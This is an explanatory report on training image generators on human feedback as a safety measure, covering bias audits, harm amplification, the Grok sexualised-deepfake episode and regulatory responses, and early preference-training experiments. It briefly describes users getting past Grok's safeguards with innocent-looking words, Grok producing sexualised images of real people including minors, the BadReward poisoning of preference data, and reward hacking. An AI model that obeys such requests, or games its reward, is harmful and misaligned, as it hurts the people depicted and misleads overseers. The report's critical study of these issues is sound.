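# Aligning text-to-image models with human intentions as a safety problem

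## What does it mean for an image generator to follow human intentions?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers at the University of Toronto built the first modern one, alignDRAW, in 2015, and its pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. By 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion were producing pictures that looked almost like photographs. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users made more than 700 million pictures in the first week.

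*Alignment* means that a text-to-image model's pictures match what people intend, including both the user and the society that the pictures reach. A model may fall short by leaving out half of what the user asked for, or by adding a stereotype or a sexual pose that nobody asked for. It may also produce, on request, a convincing photograph of something a real person never did. Many researchers hold that training a model on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of generated pictures, brings it closer to alignment and reduces the harm it does.

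### How the models work

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Training requires many captioned pictures, usually from the web. LAION-5B, one of the largest open collections, holds more than five billion image-caption pairs, which its makers scraped and filtered automatically.

In a single training step the program takes a picture x₀ with its caption c, picks a step number t between 1 and T, and mixes random noise ε into the picture, lightly if t is small and almost completely if t is close to T. A neural network receives the noisy picture xₜ, the number t and the caption, and produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The program then adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared error

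‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖².

The program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise. It estimates the noise using the user's prompt in place of the caption, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a trained model amounts to a probability distribution p(x | c), in which some pictures x are likely for a given prompt c and others are rare. Most current diffusion models run this procedure on a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computing.

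Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, to turn the prompt into numbers that the image generator can use. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own caption, and away from those of other captions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings therefore measures how well a text fits a picture. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), reports that researchers use this score to grade text-to-image models and also use CLIP as the base for models that predict human ratings. On its own, the score is a poor guide to what people like. The survey compiles its results on five datasets of human choices between pictures for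 the same prompt, and the score picked the preferred picture in 52 to 71 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

An image generator's training error does not measure whether its pictures match what anyone wants. The error is small when the model's pictures for a caption resemble the pictures that carry such captions on the web, where people write captions for their own reasons. Someone who posts a photograph as "my sister at work" leaves out her age, her clothes and the room because the photograph already shows them. A model has to fill such gaps, and it fills them with whatever is frequent in its data. If the pictures that go with a word are skewed, imitating them more accurately will not remove the skew. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces both stereotypes and explicit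 or violent pictures to the training data, and notes that explicit and violent content can appear when users have not asked for it. Diffusion models that design drug molecules have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues observe that these models typically fail to produce molecules that bind strongly to their target, because training rewarded only resemblance to known molecules.

Leading products now build image generation into chat models. OpenAI did so with GPT-4o in March 2025, shortly after Google released a similar function for Gemini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's newer image models are autoregressive, producing a picture piece by piece, much as a chat model produces words. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that reasons about a request and searches the web while making the picture. Models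 with this design still learn by imitation. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on "the joint distribution of online images and text", a record of what is online, followed by "aggressive post-training" to make the pictures useful.

Most public collections of ratings cover pictures from Stable Diffusion and its variants, and Liu and colleagues warn that these ratings can misguide the training of a different model, such as Midjourney. Published experiments are therefore better evidence about open diffusion models than about the products most people use.

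### Two senses of "alignment"

Papers in this field use "alignment" in two senses. In "text-image alignment", it means how exactly the picture shows what the prompt specifies, so a request for two red cubes should yield two cubes, both red. A clearer name for this is *prompt fidelity*. The wider sense covers everything that people intend. Lamba and colleagues define alignment as changing a model so that its outputs "adhere to specified human preferences or values". They include safety in this, meaning the absence of offensive or unsafe content, along with visual appeal and a close match to the user's intent.

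The two senses of "alignment" make results easy to misread. A paper that reports "improved alignment" may have shown only that a model counts objects better. The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues, one of the first to train an image model on human ratings, covered properties such as the number and colour of objects, so its success is little evidence of how a model handles stereotypes or nudity. From here on, this report uses "alignment" only in the wider sense.

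### Three parties and three failures

The phrase "human intentions" does not specify whose intentions count. The user who writes the prompt usually has a purpose in mind, but the image can depict or affect people who had no part in the request, such as a politician shown in an invented scene or members of a group the picture portrays. Society also has a stake, which it expresses through laws and norms. For instance, a prohibition on sexual images of children applies regardless of what the user intended.

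In a commercial product, the company turns law and norms into working rules. OpenAI promised at the 2025 launch to block child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual pictures of real people), and to apply "heightened restrictions" whenever real people appear. Such rules combine the company's reading of what society demands with its view of what customers will accept, and the company can revise them. The Decoder reported that at the same launch OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more creative freedom than DALL-E 3 had allowed, including potentially offensive content "within reason".

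Research on training image models tends to focus on the user. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) survey work published up to September 2026 and identify who shapes the goal of such training. They list end users, researchers, domain experts, and the computer models that stand in for human judges, but not the people depicted in the images.

Once the parties are separate, so are the ways in which a model can go wrong.

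| Failure | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| *Unwanted output*: a harmless prompt yields a picture that nobody wanted | A teacher asks for a portrait of a woman scientist and gets a pin-up. | The user, and women as a group |
| *Harmful obedience*: the model carries out a harmful prompt | A user asks for a photograph of a named politician taking a bribe and gets it. | The politician, and voters who believe it |
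| *Overreach*: a safeguard spoils a harmless request | A nurse asks for a drawing of how to check a breast for lumps and gets a refusal. | The user |

Overreach can also cause damage that is harder to notice than a refusal. Lamba and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid violence may also change its style or prompt fidelity in nonviolent images. A model that refused every prompt would never obey a harmful one, but it would be useless, so a safety claim is incomplete if it reports only how much harm a method removed.

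Better prompt fidelity prevents only some unwanted output. It helps when the picture lacks something the prompt specified, such as a third cat or a blue door, but not when the problem involves something the prompt left unspecified. For example, a respectful picture and a sexualized one can match the prompt "a nurse at work" equally well, so they would receive the same score for prompt fidelity.

Prompt fidelity can make harmful obedience worse. OpenAI said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. This helps a forger who wants a particular person in a particular room with particular papers on the table as much as it helps a designer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the new model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events.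 Realism and prompt fidelity are different qualities, but a deceptive picture needs both. OpenAI therefore runs checks, separate from the image model, on the prompt, on any picture the user uploads, and on the finished picture.

Lamba and colleagues give the task a compact form. The base model has learned p(x | c). Developers now also want its pictures to earn a high reward R(x, c), a number for how good the picture x is as an answer to the prompt c. Everything then depends on what goes into R. If R measures prompt fidelity alone, the best answer to a harmful prompt is the most exact harmful picture. Suppose instead that R is a sum with a penalty for harm:

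R = fidelity + looks − harm.

This is better, but in a sum, a picture's beauty can offset some harm, and Lamba and colleagues stress that safety involves hard constraints, meaning that some content must never appear. If the penalty is large enough to rule out such content, errors in measuring harm will also rule out harmless pictures, which is overreach again.

### The case for human feedback

Nobody has managed to write R down as a set of rules. A rule can forbid bare skin, but it will then forbid the nurse's drawing, and no simple rule separates a dignified portrait from a demeaning one. People make such distinctions at a glance. The case for human feedback as a safety measure starts from that observation, and it has four premises:

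1. What people want from a picture is hard to write down but easy to recognise.
2. Ratings record that recognition.
3. A model can learn from ratings, so that its pictures come closer to what the raters approve of.
4. What the model learns in this way covers harm and bias as well as looks.

Training on ratings should make a text-to-image model safer and fairer if all four hold. If the fourth fails, the same training may still produce more attractive images that match their prompts, without making the model any safer.

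*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a narrower goal. *Raters* are people whom developers pay or invite to judge generated pictures, typically by choosing among several for the same prompt. The records of their choices are *preference data*. Developers can use these data to build a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a new picture and so stands in for R, or they can fine-tune the image model on the choices directly. Both methods are *preference training*. *Safety training* is fine-tuning meant to stop the model from producing harmful pictures, and it need not involve human ratings.

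The surveys make their case largely by analogy with chat models. Developers first train those models to predict the next piece of text on a vast amount of writing, then fine-tune them, partly on human preferences, to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues take the success of this second stage as "a validated conceptual and methodological roadmap" for diffusion models. Some developers have followed it, including Stability AI, which applied preference training to the large models of its Stable Diffusion 3 family. Still, when Liu and colleagues counted alignment studies of language and diffusion models on Google Scholar in July 2025, only 2 percent concerned diffusion models.

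The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the method works for images. Liu and colleagues themselves note that judgements of images mix quality, realism, style and cultural context, and that the feedback tends to be sparser and noisier than feedback on text. A diffusion model also takes many steps to make an image, but the image is rated only at the end, so, as Lamba and colleagues explain, it is unclear which step caused a bad result.

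Premise 1 has direct support as far as the user's own wishes go. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, start from the observation that users often have a clear picture in mind and cannot put it into words. In their system the user types a rough prompt, sees a batch of varied pictures, and clicks "like" or "dislike" on each. A second model then labels every picture with features such as style, composition and brightness, from a list that the researchers refined with five senior photographers. For each possible value of a feature like style, the system computes an odds ratio,

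OR = (A × D) / (B × C),

where A is the number of liked pictures with the value, B the number of disliked pictures with it, C the number of liked pictures without it, and D the number of disliked pictures without it. If a user likes five watercolours and one oil painting, and dislikes one watercolour and five oil paintings, the ratio for watercolour is 25, far above the neutral value of 1. The next batch will then contain more watercolours, although the user never typed the word.

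The test of this system also shows that the premise assumes stable preferences. Wang and colleagues trained their 15 participants beforehand and instructed them to keep a stable preference throughout a session, which people outside a laboratory often do not do. Yan and Cheng describe users who begin with a vague idea and work out what they want by looking at candidates, so the pictures partly shape the preference they are supposed to satisfy. Recognising a harm may also require facts that the picture does not contain, such as whether the woman in it exists and whether she agreed to be depicted, whereas recognising the right watercolour takes only personal taste.

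Premise 2 depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. The datasets that Liu and colleagues compare draw on particular groups. One holds the choices of 2,659 experienced Stable Diffusion users from a public chat channel. Another has nearly 800,000 choices, all from 57 employed annotators, and a third comes from 6,394 users of one web application. Liu and colleagues fear that models trained on such data will serve a homogeneous, averaged taste, and this averaging is harder to defend because raters disagree about what is offensive. The instructions also limit what raters can express. In one dataset, 210 crowd workers compared pictures for aesthetics, quality of detail, match to the prompt, and overall merit. A worker who strongly objected to a demeaning picture could express this only through the overall choice, where it would look the same as a dislike of the colours.

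Premise 3 is true in a limited sense. Reward models predict human choices better than the plain CLIP score does. On the five collections that Liu and colleagues compile, the best reward model picks the preferred picture in 67.5 to 83.5 percent of cases, usually doing best on the collection it was trained on. The remaining errors matter because fine-tuning an image model for a high score makes it drift toward pictures that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*. As the score rises, the true quality of the pictures first improves and then declines, and the final images can be distorted or absurd despite very high scores.

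A more accurate reward model would reduce reward hacking, but it would not close what Yan and Cheng call the "Human-Proxy Gap", the distance between what people intend and the measurable goal that developers substitute for it. Information is lost when users express a wish, when developers turn that expression into a score, and when they combine several scores with fixed weights. A reward model could therefore predict its target perfectly, and the model trained with it could still disappoint because the target was incomplete. The forged bribery scene illustrates the worst case, since even a perfect prediction of which version raters find more striking contains no information about the wrong done to the politician.

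The safety claim depends mostly on premise 4, which the surveys support least. Liu and colleagues compare eight collections of feedback and describe only one, VisionPrefer, as scoring harmlessness separately. Its labels come from GPT-4 Vision, an AI model, rather than from people. The collections labeled by people cover appearance, match to the prompt and general preference. Those general preferences could still reflect concern about harm if raters regularly reject pictures that offend them, but someone would need to measure whether they do. Yan and Cheng's survey, the most recent, discusses quality, fidelity, individual taste and user control at length but mentions safety only in its agenda for future research.

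The surveys also list ways preference training could itself cause harm. In *Preference alignment on diffusion models*, Wu, Si and colleagues name the scarcity of good preference data and two risks, misaligned values and the amplification of bias. For example, if raters slightly favour pictures of young, light-skinned faces, a model trained on their preferences will show such faces more often than they appear on the web. Liu and colleagues add a security problem. In an attack called BadReward, researchers added harmless-looking examples to the preference data, which corrupted the reward model and steered the image model toward harmful content.

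Liu and colleagues also cite work in which safety training "backfired" when later fine-tuning on innocent pictures brought back the unsafe content it had suppressed. This suggests that the training had hidden the content without removing it. They describe an "alignment tax", a loss of creativity, variety and general usefulness when developers push too hard on measurable goals such as safety or prompt fidelity. This loss affects users with harmless requests, so a fair account of the benefits should include it alongside overreach.

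Researchers have tested most of these premises in experiments on open diffusion models and finished products. The following sections examine the results, starting with the bias and harm that human feedback would have to reduce.

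## What bias and harm do image generators produce?

*Demographic bias* is a form of unwanted output in which a model systematically skews which groups of people it shows, or how it shows them. To audit a model for it, researchers write prompts that mention a person but no gender or race, generate many pictures for each prompt, and count how often each group appears.

### Audits of demographic bias

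Two audits from 2023 shaped the field. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri et al.) found that Stable Diffusion produced stereotypes when given ordinary prompts naming a trait, a job or an object, and often still did when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki et al.) found that DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion all overrepresented white people and men. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both audits.

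Early audits were small, usually with fewer than 200 prompts and at most 20 pictures for each, and most of them covered only occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used 3,217 prompts. These included 1,405 everyday activities that American crowd workers had described, 737 places, 500 common objects and 575 occupations from US labour statistics. The researchers worded each prompt in five neutral ways, such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague", and generated 40 pictures per wording from each of five open models, two from the Flux family and three from the Stable Diffusion 3 family. That produced 3.2 million pictures, of which 2.3 million were usable. For each prompt p they calculated the share of pictures that showed women,

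R(p) = F / (F + M),

where F and M are the numbers of pictures showing only women and only men. The table gives averages across the five models for some groups of related prompts.

| Prompts about | Pictures showing women |
|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Baby care | 88% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Regular work activities | 34% |
| Making or worrying about money | 24% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
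| Car maintenance | 8% |
| Construction jobs | 1% |

The models drew mostly men unless the activity, place or job was stereotypically feminine. The skew was strongest for occupations, where most prompts produced almost only men. Prompts about objects were more balanced, with women typically making up about 40 percent of the people drawn. Some results don't follow human stereotypes. Prompts about musical instruments produced only 27 percent women overall, although people associate several instruments, such as the flute, with women.

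The five models associated prompts with genders in very similar ways, and the larger models were not noticeably less biased than the smaller ones, so developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models grow. But all five are open models from 2024, and a commercial product may behave differently because its developer can change the prompt before the model receives it. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) reports a small comparison that included OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, Meta's Emu was more balanced, and DALL-E favoured women. Hammad and Sowah noticed during the experiment that OpenAI was rewriting their prompts, and they suggest that this explains the difference. If they are right, their DALL-E result reflects OpenAI's editing as much as the model itself.

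Whether models are becoming less biased over time is harder to say. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose "foundation" models were becoming less biased, while models that hobbyists had adapted to a style such as anime were becoming more so. This sounds like good news about stereotypes in the main models, but the study did not measure stereotypes. Its prompts named 100 random objects, with three pictures for each, and its bias score combines three quantities:

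B = −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)].

D is larger when the unrequested objects in a model's pictures are spread more evenly. H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, so an apple on a tree raises H if the prompt didn't mention a tree. M is the share of pictures that a classifier fails to recognise as the requested object. A lower B means less bias.

On this scale, where lower is better, foundation models averaged −1.60 and anime models −1.15, largely because anime models tend to draw certain characters whatever the prompt. Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.77 in the large version 3.5, although the popular XL version, released between the two, scored worse than both at −1.45. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researchers built the method to look beyond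 social bias. A lower score means that a model adds fewer stray objects and misses fewer prompts. This is closer to prompt fidelity than to fairness, so a model could improve its score and still draw every surgeon as a man.

### How auditors decide who is in a picture

A person in a generated picture has no gender or race to report, so auditors can only record how the figure looks to an observer. With millions of pictures, that observer is usually another AI model. Girrbach and colleagues ran a program that finds people and draws a box around each one. They then cut out each box and asked a model that answers questions about pictures to label it "female", "male" or "unclear". If they had left the background in, the model might have labeled a blurred figure female because it was standing in a kitchen, and the audit would then have measured the model's stereotypes.

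The classifier matched human labels on 228 of 229 test pictures, but these were real photographs of one person each, so the test is weaker evidence of its accuracy on the small or half-hidden people in generated scenes. The researchers also discarded every picture that contained both a man and a woman, which removes some of the most balanced output a model can produce. This could make the remaining pictures look more polarised than the full set, although it can hardly account for figures like 1 percent.

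Audits of this kind provide little information about people who are neither men nor women. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the classifier's options, it assigned that label to 332 of about 5.7 million figures. This could mean that the image models almost never draw nonbinary people, or that the classifier almost never uses the label. In any case, nonbinary people don't look any particular way. The researchers accept that assigning a gender to a real person from a photograph is bad practice, but argue that it is more acceptable for generated images because no real person can be mislabelled.

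Race is even harder to judge from a picture, because racial categories differ between countries and lighting changes how dark a person's skin appears. Luccioni and colleagues generated reference pictures from prompts that stated an ethnicity and a gender, grouped them by visual similarity, and then checked which groups the pictures of each occupation most resembled. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to decide the race of each figure, but the results depend on how the models depict, say, a Latina woman, which may itself be a stereotype.

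### Mirror or amplifier?

Some people object that a model that draws male builders is only reflecting reality, since most builders are men. Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in the pictures with official US workforce figures, which they found for 365 of their occupations. They counted a skew as amplified if the majority gender in the workforce had an even larger majority in the pictures. The table restates their counts as a share of the occupations in each column.

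| Model | Male-majority jobs with amplified skew | Female-majority jobs with amplified skew |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

A model that matched each job's actual gender ratio, apart from random error, would show amplification in about half of the jobs in each column. A model that drew too many men regardless of the job would amplify the imbalance in nearly all the male-majority jobs and almost none of the others, and one that exaggerated every stereotype would score high in both columns. The Flux models seem to combine a bias toward men with exaggeration, while the bias toward men dominates in the two medium-sized Stable Diffusion models. About 40 percent of American dentists are women, but three of the five models drew mostly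 female dentists, perhaps because so many pictures of dental surgeries include hygienists and dental assistants, who are over 90 percent female.

The comparison is limited because the statistics are American, while the models learned from pictures and captions from across the web. No similar figures exist for most everyday activities, so the researchers can only hypothesise that amplification extends beyond jobs. It might extend to computer gaming, where only 9 percent of the pictures showed women, even though Girrbach and colleagues cite research finding that the typical male gamer is more stereotype than reality.

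Researchers also dispute whether models amplify the biases in their training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations with the captioned pictures it was trained on. At first the model seemed to greatly exaggerate the gender skew in its data. However, many training captions state a person's gender, while audit prompts leave it out. The amplification shrank considerably when the researchers used training examples whose captions resembled the prompts.

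Suppose, for example, that a collection holds 100 pictures of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women. People tend to mention gender when it surprises them, so 15 of the women have the caption "female mechanic", while only 5 of the men have "male mechanic". The other 75 men and 5 women have the caption "mechanic". A model that copies this data perfectly will draw women for about 6 percent of plain "mechanic" prompts, although women make up 20 percent of the mechanics in the collection. An auditor who compares these two percentages will conclude that the model amplifies bias, but the gap comes from the captions.

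This finding is more relevant to fixing the skew than to judging its harm. If captions cause much of the skew, developers could reduce it by rewriting the captions, without collecting human ratings. But whatever the cause, a user who types "a mechanic" still gets a picture of a man 94 times out of 100. The comparison with the workforce also still holds, since a model can copy its captions faithfully and still misrepresent the country. Whether pictures should match the workforce at all is a question of values, so it can't be settled by an audit.

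### Do skewed pictures change what viewers believe?

Girrbach and colleagues warn that widespread use of these models could reinforce the idea that women care for others and men earn the money. They did not study viewers, so the warning depends on other research, much of it done with search engines before image generators existed.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson showed people image search results with altered proportions of women, then asked how many women worked in the occupation. The altered results shifted estimates by about 7 percent on average. In *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had participants look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images came away with more gender-biased beliefs than those who searched for text. This suggests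 that pictures affect beliefs in a way that words on the same topics don't, possibly because a picture of a person has to show a gender while a sentence can leave it out.

In *AI-generated Faces Influence Gender Stereotypes and Racial Homogenization* (2025), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki showed participants either varied or stereotyped AI-generated faces, following a preregistered plan. The varied faces reduced participants' racial and gender biases and the stereotyped faces increased them, whether or not the faces were labeled as AI-generated.

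Together these experiments are fairly good evidence that skewed pictures can shift beliefs in the expected direction, since the researchers controlled who saw what. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is outside a laboratory. Participants looked at a concentrated set of pictures and answered questions about the same topic, whereas most people see generated pictures one at a time, mixed with photographs, films and the people they know. Constant exposure over years could add up to a larger effect than one session, or the effect of each picture could fade before the next one arrives. Stated beliefs also do not show whether anyone hires differently or chooses a different career.

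### Harmful content that nobody requested

Other unwanted output is sexual, violent or demeaning. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Hao, Shelby and colleagues at Google gave the name *harm amplification* to cases where a picture is more harmful than the prompt that produced it. In one of their methods, one classifier rates the prompt's level of harm, another rates the picture's, and the picture counts as amplified if its level is higher. A nude would count if the prompt was "a woman on a beach" but not if it was "a nude woman". This separates the model's contribution to the harm from the user's, which a count of harmful pictures can't do. The method depends on both classifiers using comparable scales, and the text classifier may rate a coded or ambiguous prompt as harmless when the user knew exactly what it would produce.

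Sexual content is the clearest case. Hao and colleagues found more sexual amplification in pictures of women than of men, and Girrbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which models produced overly sexualized images of women, particularly for prompts about regions in the Global South. Counting the men and women in a model's pictures would not reveal this, because the model could draw equal numbers of each and still show only the women undressed. Neutral prompts can also produce explicit images. When Girrbach and colleagues collected 20 pictures by one Flux model that their classifier had labelled nonbinary, they had to withhold one for explicit content, although every prompt in the study described an ordinary person, place, object or job. One picture does not establish a rate, but it shows that the problem persisted after the models of 2022.

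*T2ISafety*, a benchmark by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of harms in three domains: fairness, toxicity (including sexual and violent content) and privacy. The researchers divided these domains into 12 tasks and 44 categories, collected about 70,000 prompts, and had people label 68,000 generated pictures to train a model to judge the rest. They tested 12 diffusion models and found persistent racial skews, a tendency to produce toxic content, and large differences in how well the models protected privacy. Some of these problems remained in models that developers had altered to remove harmful concepts.

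The spread across domains is the most useful result because it shows that a good score on one harm does not guarantee a good score on another. The toxicity results are less informative about harm amplification because some of the toxicity prompts describe harmful content themselves, and a model that draws what they describe is following a harmful request.

### Harmful requests obeyed: Grok

The largest documented case of harmful obedience began in the last week of 2025 and involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is also available through the social network X. Grok can edit photographs as well as generate new pictures, so a user can upload a photo of a real person and describe only the change. The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law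 for businesses.

Two changes to the product made the abuse easier. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a person's facial likeness in edited pictures. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. According to the companies, "adversarial users" then discovered that innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the safeguards and produced sexualised pictures of identifiable people. When someone made such a request to the @Grok account in a public thread, the result was public by default, so the person in the photograph and everyone who followed them could see it. The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. On the same day the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, estimated to be between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing.

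Estimates of the scale differ, partly because they count different things. News reports put the total at 1.8 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million over the same eleven days, including more than 23,000 images of children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, analysed a sample of over 20,000 pictures that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 81 percent of the people in minimal clothing looked like women, and that Google's Gemini model estimated the ages.

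These figures have the same weakness as the gender audits, because a classifier guessed age and clothing from appearance, and the sample does not show who had consented. The Privacy Commissioner took no position on the exact number, and X's own figures do not establish it. By March 2026 X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful pictures made in its separate app. Even by the lowest public estimate, the product routinely carried out such requests.

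In mid-January X said that Grok would stop "undressing" pictures of real people in places where doing so is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). When AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January, close to 10 percent of the pictures showed people in minimal clothing, down from more than half. New restrictions probably explain part of that drop, but a fading craze might too, and the percentage doesn't show how many such pictures Grok produced in total. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised pictures even after users said that the people in them had not consented. The article doesn't date those tests, so they may predate later safeguards.

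The Canadian investigation is the only major regulatory inquiry described here to have reached findings. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that xAI and X had broken the law and launched the tool without proper safeguards. The companies had argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that people made the pictures for personal or artistic purposes. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and earned money from it. He found that they needed the express consent of the people depicted and had no process for obtaining it. He acknowledged that they had since added safeguards, but said they had not shown that these worked, and he left the matter unresolved. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), he recommended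 that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards, but he cannot compel the companies to comply.

In Britain the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom decided in February that xAI, the company that makes the model, fell outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation around the world. But the data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), is formally investigating both companies over their use of personal data.

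The European Union opened its own case on 26 January to determine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X did not. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act, and none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

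In early December 2026 the Commission's case was still open, and a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools was taking effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, because existing law already required X to look for such risks and the Commission had not yet enforced it.

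## How are human ratings turned into training?

Preference training changes an image generator itself, usually before release, whereas regulators act after people have begun using it. Each step from the ratings to the finished model loses some of what the raters thought, which can include their objections to harmful pictures.

### The first experiment

In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues took a method that had already worked for chat models and applied it to pictures in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They wrote about 2,700 short prompts by combining 25 objects with colours, numbers from one to six, and backgrounds, such as "two green dogs in a city". Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced about 27,500 pictures for these prompts. Labellers saw three pictures for the same prompt and marked each "good" if it matched the prompt and "bad" if it did not. They approved 70 percent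 of the pictures that tested colour but only 34 percent of those that tested counting.

The researchers then trained a reward model, a small network that takes the CLIP embeddings of a picture x and a prompt c and outputs a score r(x, c). Training minimizes the squared error (y − r(x, c))², where y is 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one. The researchers also used a program to generate wrong prompts for each good picture, such as "green dog" for a red dog, and trained the reward model to pick out the correct one. On prompts about new objects, the reward model matched people's choices about 80 percent of the time, more often than the plain CLIP score did.

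Finally, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by minimising

L = E₁[−r(x, c) log p(x | c)] + β E₂[−log p(x | c)].

The first average, E₁, runs over pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. Reducing −log p(x | c) makes the model more likely to produce picture x for prompt c. The reward weights each picture, so one with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second average, E₂, runs over 625,000 captioned pictures from the web and keeps the model close to its original training, with β setting the strength. A diffusion model's p(x | c) can't be computed exactly, so the noise-prediction error from ordinary training replaces −log p(x | c).

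The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on 120 prompts, half of them about objects that the labellers had never rated. Nine people compared its pictures with the original model's for each prompt. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly. At least seven people preferred the original model's image quality in 15 percent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 10 percent. Some of the new pictures had garish colours or duplicated objects, and pictures for the same prompt sometimes varied less. Lee and colleagues suspect that the garish colours came from the ratings, because they had asked labellers mainly whether pictures matched the prompt, and similar pictures had scored well.

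They also tried leaving Stable Diffusion unchanged, generating 16 pictures for each prompt and keeping the four with the highest reward. In 46 percent of comparisons, at least seven of nine raters thought these matched the prompt better than four random pictures, and quality did not decline. Much of the benefit was therefore available without fine-tuning, but it required generating more pictures for every request.

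This experiment supports the premise that a model can learn from ratings, but not the claim that this finding extends to safety. None of the 25 objects was a person, so the model could not have learned anything from the ratings about how to depict people.

### Collecting preference data

The labels "good" and "bad" are enough to judge whether a picture shows the right number of dogs, but not to judge a request such as "a melancholy queen in the style of an oil painting", where several pictures may be acceptable and one is still better. Later projects therefore asked people to compare pictures. Three reward models from 2023, HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, became standard tools, and the comparisons used to train them were collected in very different ways.

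*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) bases its Human Preference Score (HPS) on choices users had already made, rather than on newly collected ratings. The researchers downloaded the history of a channel on the chat service Discord where people used Stable Diffusion through a bot. The bot usually offered four pictures, and the user could send one back for refinement. The researchers counted that picture as preferred and the others as rejected.

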